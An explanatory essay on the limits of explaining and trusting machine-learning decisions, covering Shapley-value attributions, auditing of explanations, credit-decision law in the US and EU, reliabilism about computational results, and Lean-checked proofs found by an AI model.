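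### Why reading the model doesn't work

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "Is the income below €30,000?", that ends in a number. XGBoost builds hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their numbers. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) considers a model of 200 trees, each four questions deep. One prediction depends on the answers to as many as 800 questions, and the whole model can contain 3,000. In a model of heart disease, one measurement from an exercise test might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds, combined with different features each time.

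Such combinations matter because the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. A missed payment may be a bad sign for someone with a low income but mean little for someone with a high one. With 300 features, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three that could interact, too many for anyone to examine.

Some features also carry overlapping information, such as income, rent and postcode, so a model can rely on any one of them or spread the weight over all three. If a developer removes income and retrains the model, its predictions may hardly change, even if the original model relied heavily on income.

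A short list of reasons can be correct and still leave out most of the calculation. Suppose an applicant's score is 80 points below average. Four features lower it by 5 points each, and the other 296 lower it by about 0.2 points each. A letter that names only those four features accounts for a quarter of the shortfall.

### Shapley values

The usual way to summarise so many influences is *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a share of the credit for one output. The most popular version, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among people who contribute in different combinations. SHAP treats the features as the contributors and the model's output as the proceeds.

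As a small example, the table divides the lender's 1,000 borrowers by income as well as payment record and gives the model's predicted risk of default for each group.

| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 50 borrowers, 30% | 65 borrowers, 7.7% |
| No missed payment | 250 borrowers, 3.6% | 635 borrowers, 3.3% |

We want to explain why a borrower who has a low income and missed a payment has a 30% risk. The average risk is 5%, so there are 25 percentage points to divide between the two features. Let $v(S)$ be the average risk among borrowers who match her on the features in the set $S$. The value of $v$ is 5% if we know neither feature, 17.4% if we know only about the missed payment, 8% if we know only about the low income, and 30% if we know both.

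1. If we learn about the payment first, it adds 12.4 points, and the income then adds 12.6.
2. If we learn about the income first, it adds 3 points, and the payment then adds 22.
3. Averaging the two orders gives the missed payment 17.2 points and the low income 7.8, which together make 25.

For $d$ features, which form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

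The term in brackets is what feature $j$ adds once we know the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $j$. With two features, each fraction is 1/2, as in the example.

The formula requires $v$ for every subset of the features, and there are $2^d$ subsets, as many as there are missingness patterns. For 300 features that is again about $10^{90}$. Software has several ways to avoid evaluating them all. Linear models have a simple formula, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Sampling can work well even when there are far too many subsets to evaluate. If a feature's contribution typically varies by ten points from one order to another, averaging over 1,000 random orders leaves an error of about 0.3 points.

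Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder, since most models need a value for every input. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most common definitions. The *observational* one, used above, averages over people who share the known features. The *interventional* one keeps the known values and draws the others from the whole population, even if the resulting combination is rare or impossible. In the example, 30% of all borrowers have a low income, so the value for the missed payment alone becomes $0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 7.7\% = 14.4\%$ instead of 17.4%. The missed payment then gets 16.4 points and the low income 8.6.

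### Identical predictions, different reasons

The choice can matter much more when features are closely related. Suppose $x_1$ is the income on an applicant's tax return and $x_2$ the income on her payslips, both in thousands of euros, and the two are equal for everyone in the lender's data. One model calculates a credit score as $2x_1$ and another as $x_1 + x_2$. Both give everyone in the data the same score, so no test on these data can distinguish them.

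For a linear model in which feature $j$ has the weight $w_j$, the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

If the average income is 30 and the applicant earns 20, both models give her a score of 40, which is 20 below the average score. The table shows how each explanation divides this shortfall, and includes a third model that gives every applicant the same score as the other two do.

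| Model | Tax return ($x_1$) | Payslips ($x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | −20 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | −10 | −10 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | −30 | +10 |

Under the last explanation, the low income on her payslips counts in her favour. These differences matter in practice if one of the records is wrong. If she gets the tax return corrected from 20 to 25 and the payslips stay the same, her score rises by 10 points under $2x_1$, by 5 under $x_1 + x_2$ and by 15 under $3x_1 - x_2$.

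Observational Shapley values give all three models the same explanation, −10 for each record, because knowing either income reveals the other. But this explanation attributes half of the shortfall to the payslips even under $2x_1$, which doesn't use them. Here, no method can both give the same explanation for models that predict identically and attribute the shortfall only to features that the model uses.

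Models that are about equally accurate can make conflicting predictions for individual cases, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Their explanations can also differ, which is called *explanation multiplicity*. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often explanations differ. It trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. The models' average accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. For cases in which all five models gave the same yes-or-no prediction, the study made 93,510 comparisons between the SHAP explanations of two models.

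For 20 of the datasets, the paper reports that the models differed in at least one of their three most important features in 76.8% of the comparisons. In 8.0% they had none of the three in common. This is much more agreement than chance would produce, since two random lists of three would have nothing in common 29% of the time with ten features to choose from, and 60% with twenty. The explanations are therefore clearly related but not interchangeable.

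Explanations disagreed most when the models were of different kinds. The average rank correlation between two explanations was 0.68 when both models were tree-based, but 0.42 when one was tree-based and the other linear. For datasets with more than 50 features, the correlation for these mixed pairs fell to 0.29. On census data about income, XGBoost's explanations consistently gave marital status, relationship and occupation as the main reasons, while logistic regression's gave education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have found a warning sign only in logistic regression's explanations.

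The study attributes the disagreement to the kind of model, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Two models count as agreeing if both predict "yes", even if one gives it a probability of 51% and the other 95%, so some explanations differ because the predicted probabilities do. As a control, the study retrained XGBoost with a different random seed and got exactly the same explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve little or no randomness, so this probably compared two identical models. When the study retrained neural networks, the rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, although the two networks were of the same kind.

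An explanation may still describe its own model accurately. The applicant can reasonably ask for the reasons behind the lender's model's decision, even if other models would have produced different ones. But those reasons partly depend on which software the lender chose, so they may not be the facts that make her a credit risk. The lender can check how much the reasons depend on that choice by training several models and comparing their explanations. When the average rank correlation among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the correlation was below 0.5.

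### What an attribution doesn't tell the applicant

An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score will probably conclude that a higher income would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a conclusion may be no better than a guess.

A feature can have a negative Shapley value even when increasing it would raise the model's output. Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and its output is $x^2 - x$. Let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 equally often in the population. The outputs are then 2, 0 and 0, with an average of 2/3. For a person with $x = 1$, the Shapley value is $0 - 2/3 = -2/3$, so the feature seems to lower the output. Yet increasing $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The Shapley value compares her output with the population average, so it doesn't show what a small change in $x$ would do, which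 is what she wants to know.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output, so $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone.

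SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near a particular case. Call the probability of a correct answer $a$ for rising models and $b$ for falling ones, taking the worst model of each type. The theorem states that

$$a + b \le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves $a + b = 1$. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the case, such as whether the model responds to a feature or ignores it.

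The proof constructs a model that behaves in any desired way near the applicant, then changes its behavior elsewhere until her attribution takes any desired value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution and behave in opposite ways near her. The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around her value, that the comparison population includes values outside the range she is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to allow these changes, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

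For linear models, the attributions reveal the effect of each feature. Even for complicated models, the slope of the output at the applicant's feature values correctly gives the effect of extremely small changes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The slope and other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

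A more direct way to answer the applicant's question is to change her income in the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries like this can outperform many complex attribution methods once the question is precise. Trying 20 values for each of 300 features takes 6,000 runs, which is usually quick. Trying every combination of 20 values for each pair of features takes about 18 million, and larger combinations soon become impractical. The result also shows only how the model responds to the changed input. If the applicant actually changed jobs to earn more, her length of employment would change too.

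Günther and colleagues studied how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the set of models consistent with it is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if we know the tree is shallow. The model's slope is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if we know limits on the function's slope and curvature.

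A lender could therefore make an explanation more useful by adding a guarantee about the model. Suppose that, at the applicant's current income, her risk falls by 0.2 percentage points per extra €1,000, and the lender guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.02 points with each extra €1,000. An extra €5,000 must then lower her risk by between 0.75 and 1.25 points. Without the guarantee, she couldn't tell from the rate alone how a raise of that size would affect her risk. But she would have to trust the guarantee, or someone would have to check it.

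### Checking explanations from outside

Lenders and employers may have reasons to give misleading explanations. A company that rejects applicants because of their age would rather cite their qualifications. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases an auditor would need to detect misleading explanations without access to the model. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with the decision and explanation for each, as applicants might if they pooled their decision letters.

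The method relies on explanations that imply something about other people. "We refused you because you earn under €20,000 and missed a payment" suggests that the lender also refuses most others who fit that description. If the sample shows that the lender accepted many of them, the explanation is misleading. A *local explanation* consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An explanation is bad if the rule gives a different result from the model for more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

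The difficulty depends mainly on the share of the population that falls into the smallest region, $\lambda$. If 1% of applicants fit a description, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, but if one in a million fits it, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody but the applicant herself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With fewer, there are models and explanations for which any given auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also found a method for which, apart from constants and logarithms,

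$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases are enough. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerated error in the threshold $\gamma$, as a fraction of it, and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerated error in the estimated share of bad explanations. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1% to one in a million makes the second term 10,000 times as large.

The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as features are added. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions, each true of half the applicants, are all true of about one applicant in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also constructed a dataset of points on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for ten features and one in 69 trillion for 30.

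This dataset is artificial, and real ones may allow larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check some explanations when the data is a table with few features, particularly explanations from the Anchors method, which looks for the largest region where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule. This exclusion does little to help auditors, because they can't test an explanation against other applicants' letters if it implies nothing about those applicants.

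The results also depend on the auditor being unable to choose which cases to examine. An auditor who can run the model could invent 100 applicants who fit a description, however rare, and see how many the model refuses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even with access, an auditor's results can depend heavily on which comparison the auditor chooses, as Angdembay (2026) found in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* when testing explanations that point to patterns inside a language model.

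### Models that people can read

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using only models simple enough to read. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to after-the-fact explanations of complex models in important decisions, because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther et al.). The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate.

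Krishnamoorthy measured this loss for a new type of readable model, a *source-disjoint tree ensemble*, in which each original feature can appear in only one tree.

1. The program makes a list of building blocks from the original features and simple combinations of two of them.
2. It grows up to ten small trees, one after another. Once a tree has used a feature, later trees can't use it.
3. It discards the numbers at the ends of the trees and calculates new ones for all the trees together, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Building blocks that no tree has used can also get a weight of their own.

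A prediction is then the sum of one number from each tree and a few separate terms. A reviewer can find all of a tree's uses of income in one place instead of 30.

Krishnamoorthy compared the method with five others on 12 datasets, most of them medical. The table shows four of those five and gives the number of conditions someone would have to read to review the whole model. The last two columns are for the dataset with the most features, which are 178 measurements of brain activity used to detect epileptic seizures.

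| Method | Mean AUC | Mean conditions to read | AUC, 178 features | Conditions, 178 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 | 0.990 | 442 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 0.987 | 152 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.853 | 13,597 | 0.991 | 145,155 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 0.995 | 9,608 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 0.993 | 51,150 |

On average, the new model's AUC was only 0.008 lower than XGBoost's, and it had about a twenty-fifth as many conditions. XGBoost was more accurate on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. On the seizure data, the new model's AUC was 0.990 and XGBoost's was 0.995, which means the new model put a random pair of one seizure and one non-seizure case in the wrong order about twice as often, 1.0% of the time instead of 0.5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed seizure would be.

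The Explainable Boosting Machine, which its developers designed to be readable, was the most accurate method on average. It adds up a curve for each feature and a limited number of interactions between pairs of features. Counting conditions probably makes it look harder to read than it is, because a curve with 100 steps counts as many conditions even though a person can take it in at a glance. These results are evidence against the idea that readable models must be less accurate. However, 11 of the 12 datasets had fewer than 600 cases and at most 30 features, so they are weak evidence about a lender with millions of customers and hundreds of features.

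Even 442 conditions are a lot to read, and someone who reads them may not understand them. Each of the 178 features is the voltage at one moment within a second of recording, and a doctor has no way to judge whether a threshold for the 57th reading makes medical sense. Several readable models can also fit the same data equally well. Reading the models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, for example, doesn't show which one will be right about an applicant whose tax return and payslips disagree.

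### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender who refuses credit to give specific reasons. The lender can either state the reasons at once or tell the applicant that she has a right to them on request, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

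*Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on the regulation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules. It requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to be helpful.

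The law also lets a lender choose the reasons in different ways. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 30 points for her payment record and 20 for her income. If people who just passed average 50 and 25, the main reason is her payment record, with a shortfall of 20 points against 5 for income. If all applicants average 52 and 45, the main reason is her income, with a shortfall of 25 points against 22 for her payment record. Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. That isn't true of a model with interactions, so a lender using one needs something like Shapley values to choose the reasons.

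The CFPB's circular on complex models, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022).

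The duty to give reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so American lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal, although the bureau's explicit warning about complex algorithms is no longer in force. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters: discrimination through unequal effects, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes.

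The main EU ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court had ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that this right also covers credit scores if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises.

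The court held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed her result. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

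A company can find out what would have changed the result by running its model again with different inputs, without choosing between versions of the Shapley value. The answer still depends on the model. To raise the earlier applicant's score from 40 to 50, the income on her tax return would have to be €5,000 higher under $2x_1$, but €10,000 higher under $x_1 + x_2$ if her payslips stayed the same. With hundreds of features, many different changes could reverse a refusal, and the company can choose which to mention.

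The Austrian customer also had reason to doubt what the company told her. The information she received showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. Such a list could contain trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company objecting on these grounds must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

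## Checking a conclusion without following the reasoning

The Austrian customer wanted to know how the company had calculated her credit assessment, but people often trust results they can't trace. Few users of a pocket calculator know how it finds a square root. They can rely on it without knowing this because calculators have a long record of being right, and anyone who doubts an answer can square it and see whether the original number comes back.

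### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that a computer can cause this by discarding its intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them, or by keeping more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{300}$ possible paths, far too many to check one by one.

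Julian Newman objects that well-designed software isn't opaque, because people can understand and correct it one module at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good design itself creates opacity, since modules work by hiding details from the programmers who use them.

Durán and Formanek's solution is *computational reliabilism*, the theory that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. It adapts an older theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which can explain how people know things by sight without knowing how eyes work. Durán and Formanek also expect people to have reasons for considering the process reliable, and they name four sources: tests of whether the program calculates correctly and matches reality, tests of whether its results hold up under varied conditions, its history of successes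 and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory to machine learning, where the evidence can also include performance metrics and the developers' research culture.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept the basic idea but argue that reliability depends partly on the user. Their example is a rescue robot that draws a radiation map for the police. The map works for radiation from solid objects but not for a laboratory contaminated by a spill. Suppose the map is wrong in ten of 100 rooms, and eight of those ten contain spills. An officer who believes the map everywhere is wrong in 10% of the rooms. An officer who knows that the map fails for spills and disregards it in those eight rooms is wrong in two of the other 92, or about 2%.

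They also argue that the required reliability depends on what is at stake. For example, a driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and is 99% sure that it opens on Saturday. If a late deposit would cost him €20, his expected loss from waiting is 20 cents, and he can drive home. If it would cost him €100,000, his expected loss is €1,000, and he should check the opening hours first. Some philosophers deny that the stakes affect whether he *knows* that the bank will be open, but even if they are right, he should check when €100,000 is at stake.

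Most people can't assess a system's reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent institutions to do it, perhaps with something like clinical trials. These institutions would still need a list of the system's components, the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and the countermeasures against them. Such a list is much less than a full explanation, but it helps testers work out where errors are likely.

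### How long a clean record must be

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty tests without a failure rule out error rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. To show that errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

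A system that barely meets the standard will probably not pass. If its true error rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. A system with a true error rate of one in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

Few organisations can collect that many cases. A hospital that confirms the diagnosis of 20 patients a day needs more than four years to reach 30,000. If the developers replace the model every six months, the hospital gets about 3,600 cases per version, which can at best rule out error rates above roughly one in 1,200. The tests must also be independent. If a tester reaches 30,000 by making ten near-copies of each of 3,000 cases, they may provide little more evidence than 3,000 tests.

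### Which past cases count

A track record is evidence about a new case only if the past cases were similar. Suppose a diagnostic system was wrong for 100 of 10,000 past patients, an error rate of 1%. Among the 400 patients under 30, it was wrong for 20, or 5%. Twelve of those 400 were pregnant, and it was right about all of them, which is consistent with any error rate up to 22%. If the next patient is 26 and pregnant, she belongs to all three groups, and her estimated chance of an error depends on which group is used.

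All three figures are correct, but they describe different groups. The narrower the group, the more closely it resembles the patient and the less evidence there is about it. With hundreds of features, no past patient matches her exactly. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. No formula solves it, because someone has to judge which features affect the system's accuracy. The doctor might reasonably ignore the patient's postcode but not her pregnancy, since pregnancy changes the normal range of many blood tests. That judgement requires medical knowledge and some idea of what the system responds to.

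It is easy to misjudge which cases are similar. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes a program that was very good at telling huskies from wolves in photographs. Researchers found that it relied on whether there was snow in the background. Anyone who assumed that it recognised the animals would have counted a husky in a garden and a husky on a ski slope as similar cases.

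This example bears on a dispute about rare but absurd errors. Humphreys argues that they should affect our assessment of an algorithm however seldom they occur. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, defends reliabilism against this objection. Both positions have some merit. One absurd error in 10,000 cases barely changes the error rate, but it can reveal that the system relies on snow rather than on animals. The earlier successes are then much weaker evidence that the system will work on photographs taken elsewhere.

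Random sampling avoids part of the problem. If testers draw their cases at random from the patients the system will serve, the error rate applies to those patients on average. It still doesn't apply to each group among them, and distribution shift can make it out of date.

### Right once and right every time

A record of single answers can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. Model A always fails on the same 3% of questions. Model B can answer every question but makes a random slip 3% of the time. If a tester asks each question four times, the models differ a great deal:

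| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Correct at least once in four tries | 97% | 99.9999% |
| Correct in all four tries | 97% | 88.5% |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model can't get full marks by succeeding on only one wording.

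Of the 18 models tested, the five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They reached 100% on a lenient score that requires only one success in several tries. But on a strict score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

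The best models are therefore more like Model B: they can solve these problems but don't always do so. This inconsistency matters most in automated work, where nobody reads each answer. A task with 20 steps, each done correctly 97% of the time, succeeds only 54% of the time if the errors are independent and one error ruins the result. But asking the same question again can expose Model B's errors, which it can't do for Model A's.

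Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text, so more computing time is not a general solution.

The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes failures more common than in everyday use, so the scores don't measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. The test is also too small to show that a model is extremely reliable. By the $3/n$ rule, a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only rule out error rates above about 0.6%, or above 2.2% if the four questions in a family are so alike that they count as one.

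### Plans and enemy intentions

To build a track record, someone has to check whether each answer was right. An analyst can do this when a program labels a vehicle as a tank, by looking at the image, and Pfaff considers past performance a suitable basis for trust in such cases. He objects to relying on it when a system proposes a plan or interprets an enemy's intentions. Nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work, and the result may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

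Pfaff's historical example is General Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant violated accepted principles by leaving his supply lines behind, moving between two enemy forces and crossing the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the opportunity Grant saw. Vicksburg fell, but Pfaff admits that Grant's decision may have been a gamble made under political pressure.

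The objection is strong for single decisions, but luck averages out over many. War plans could therefore have a track record in principle, though building one is mostly impractical. If one kind of plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, a researcher would need about 390 comparable battles with each kind, or 780 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Christopher Lawrence's study used 752 past battles, and those differed in weapons, terrain and almost everything else. War games could supply enough battles, but their results depend on the designers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

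Pfaff proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, machines, data and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He lists 13 measures in three groups:

- *Representation*, such as whether the displays match the situation at the right level of detail, make uncertainty visible and draw attention to anomalies.
- *Inference*, such as whether a hypothesis explains the evidence, agrees with what the staff already know and helps the commander decide.
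- *Output and adaptation*, such as whether decisions are timely and correct, and whether the system improves with feedback.

He illustrates the method with armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for defence and placed too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. To measure plausibility, they would list the rival hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how far each explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. They would then search for radio signals or supply trucks that fit one hypothesis better than another. After each round, they would score all the measures again and track how the scores change.

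Some of these measures depend on the very knowledge that Pfaff says is missing. For anomaly detection he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a system raises 40 alarms, 30 of them real, and misses another 20 anomalies, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.67. Calculating these scores requires knowing which anomalies were real, so they measure the system's track record. Measures such as plausibility and coherence don't require this knowledge, but they rely on human judgement. A skilful enemy will try to make a false explanation plausible, so a successful feint would score well on these measures.

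Pfaff concedes that a decision can be fully assessed only after someone has carried it out, and that how confident a commander should be before acting is partly subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander accepts. He also concedes that people may not be able to tell whether a system reliably fits a changing environment, so he settles for a fit that is better than the enemy's. The monograph doesn't test whether systems with higher scores lead to better decisions. The measures seem most useful for rejecting bad conclusions, because a hypothesis that contradicts known facts is suspect regardless of what produced it, while one that agrees with them may still be wrong.

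### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, an answer can come with evidence that makes its source irrelevant. Sometimes the evidence is short. Three mathematicians had conjectured that a certain measure of surface area, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, is always below 2 for convex shapes in any number of dimensions. Khaitan and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a counterexample while it was still choosing problems for their study. It is a cube, and for a nine-dimensional one with sides of length 4.8, each of the 18 faces contributes equally and the total is

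$$18\,e^{-36/25}\,\operatorname{erf}(6/5)^8 \approx 2.01.$$

Here erf is a standard function that spreadsheets can calculate. Anyone who can derive the formula can confirm that the conjecture is false without knowing how the model found the cube.

A person may overlook a mistake in a long proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, where $m$ and $n$ are whole numbers. Their sum is $2m + 2n = 2(m+n)$, which is even. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, uses fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

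A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a professor, a student or a language model. Even if the model is overconfident and wrong in 999 of 1,000 attempts, the one proof the kernel accepts is as good as any other. Readers need to trust only the kernel and the axioms, so the author doesn't need a track record.

Khaitan and colleagues checked the 13 Lean files from their study, about 13,000 lines in total, for things that can still weaken a Lean proof. None of the files contains "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a step. They also don't add their own axioms or use commands that bypass the kernel. The three main results the researchers checked in most detail rest only on the three standard axioms used throughout Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics.

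Some files include certain facts as explicit assumptions because Mathlib doesn't yet cover all the geometry involved. In two of the nine solved problems, for example, the proof assumes a known type of compactness result and derives the rest. Lean then guarantees that the conclusion holds if the assumption does.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The proof checker Lean guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but that statement may differ from what people meant. For example, "Every prime number divisible by 4 is greater than 1,000" is true and has a valid proof, because no prime number is divisible by 4. Someone who saw only that the proof was accepted might not realize that the statement doesn't describe any actual prime.

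Something similar happened with a problem labelled L2. It concerns functions $f(x,y)$ that curve upwards everywhere and satisfy an equation containing a number $a$. The written question stated that, under a further technical condition, all such functions are quadratic whenever $a$ is outside the range from $-2/3$ to $-1/3$. The model disproved this in four steps:

1. The equation concerns $w = (\det D^2 f)^a$, where $\det D^2 f$ is a positive number that measures how strongly $f$ curves. It requires a weighted sum of the second derivatives of $w$ to be zero.
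2. The model chose $a = 0$, which the question allowed. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so $w = 1$ everywhere.
3. The derivatives of a constant are zero, so every function of this kind satisfies the equation.
4. One of them is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2) + x^4$, which is not quadratic. The statement is therefore false.

The proof is correct, and Lean accepted it without extra assumptions. But the mathematicians who posed the problem were interested in cases where the equation imposes a real condition. The written version of another problem, L30, left out the requirement that certain surfaces be counted a whole number of times, and the model's counterexample used surfaces counted a fractional number of times. Khaitan and colleagues classified both answers as failures.

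The researchers also checked whether each formal statement matched its written version. One language model translated the Lean statement literally back into English, and another compared the translation with the written version. In an earlier draft, this audit found one statement that lacked a rescaling condition, leaving one of its hypotheses without real content, and another that was missing part of its conclusion. After the researchers corrected both, all 13 files passed.

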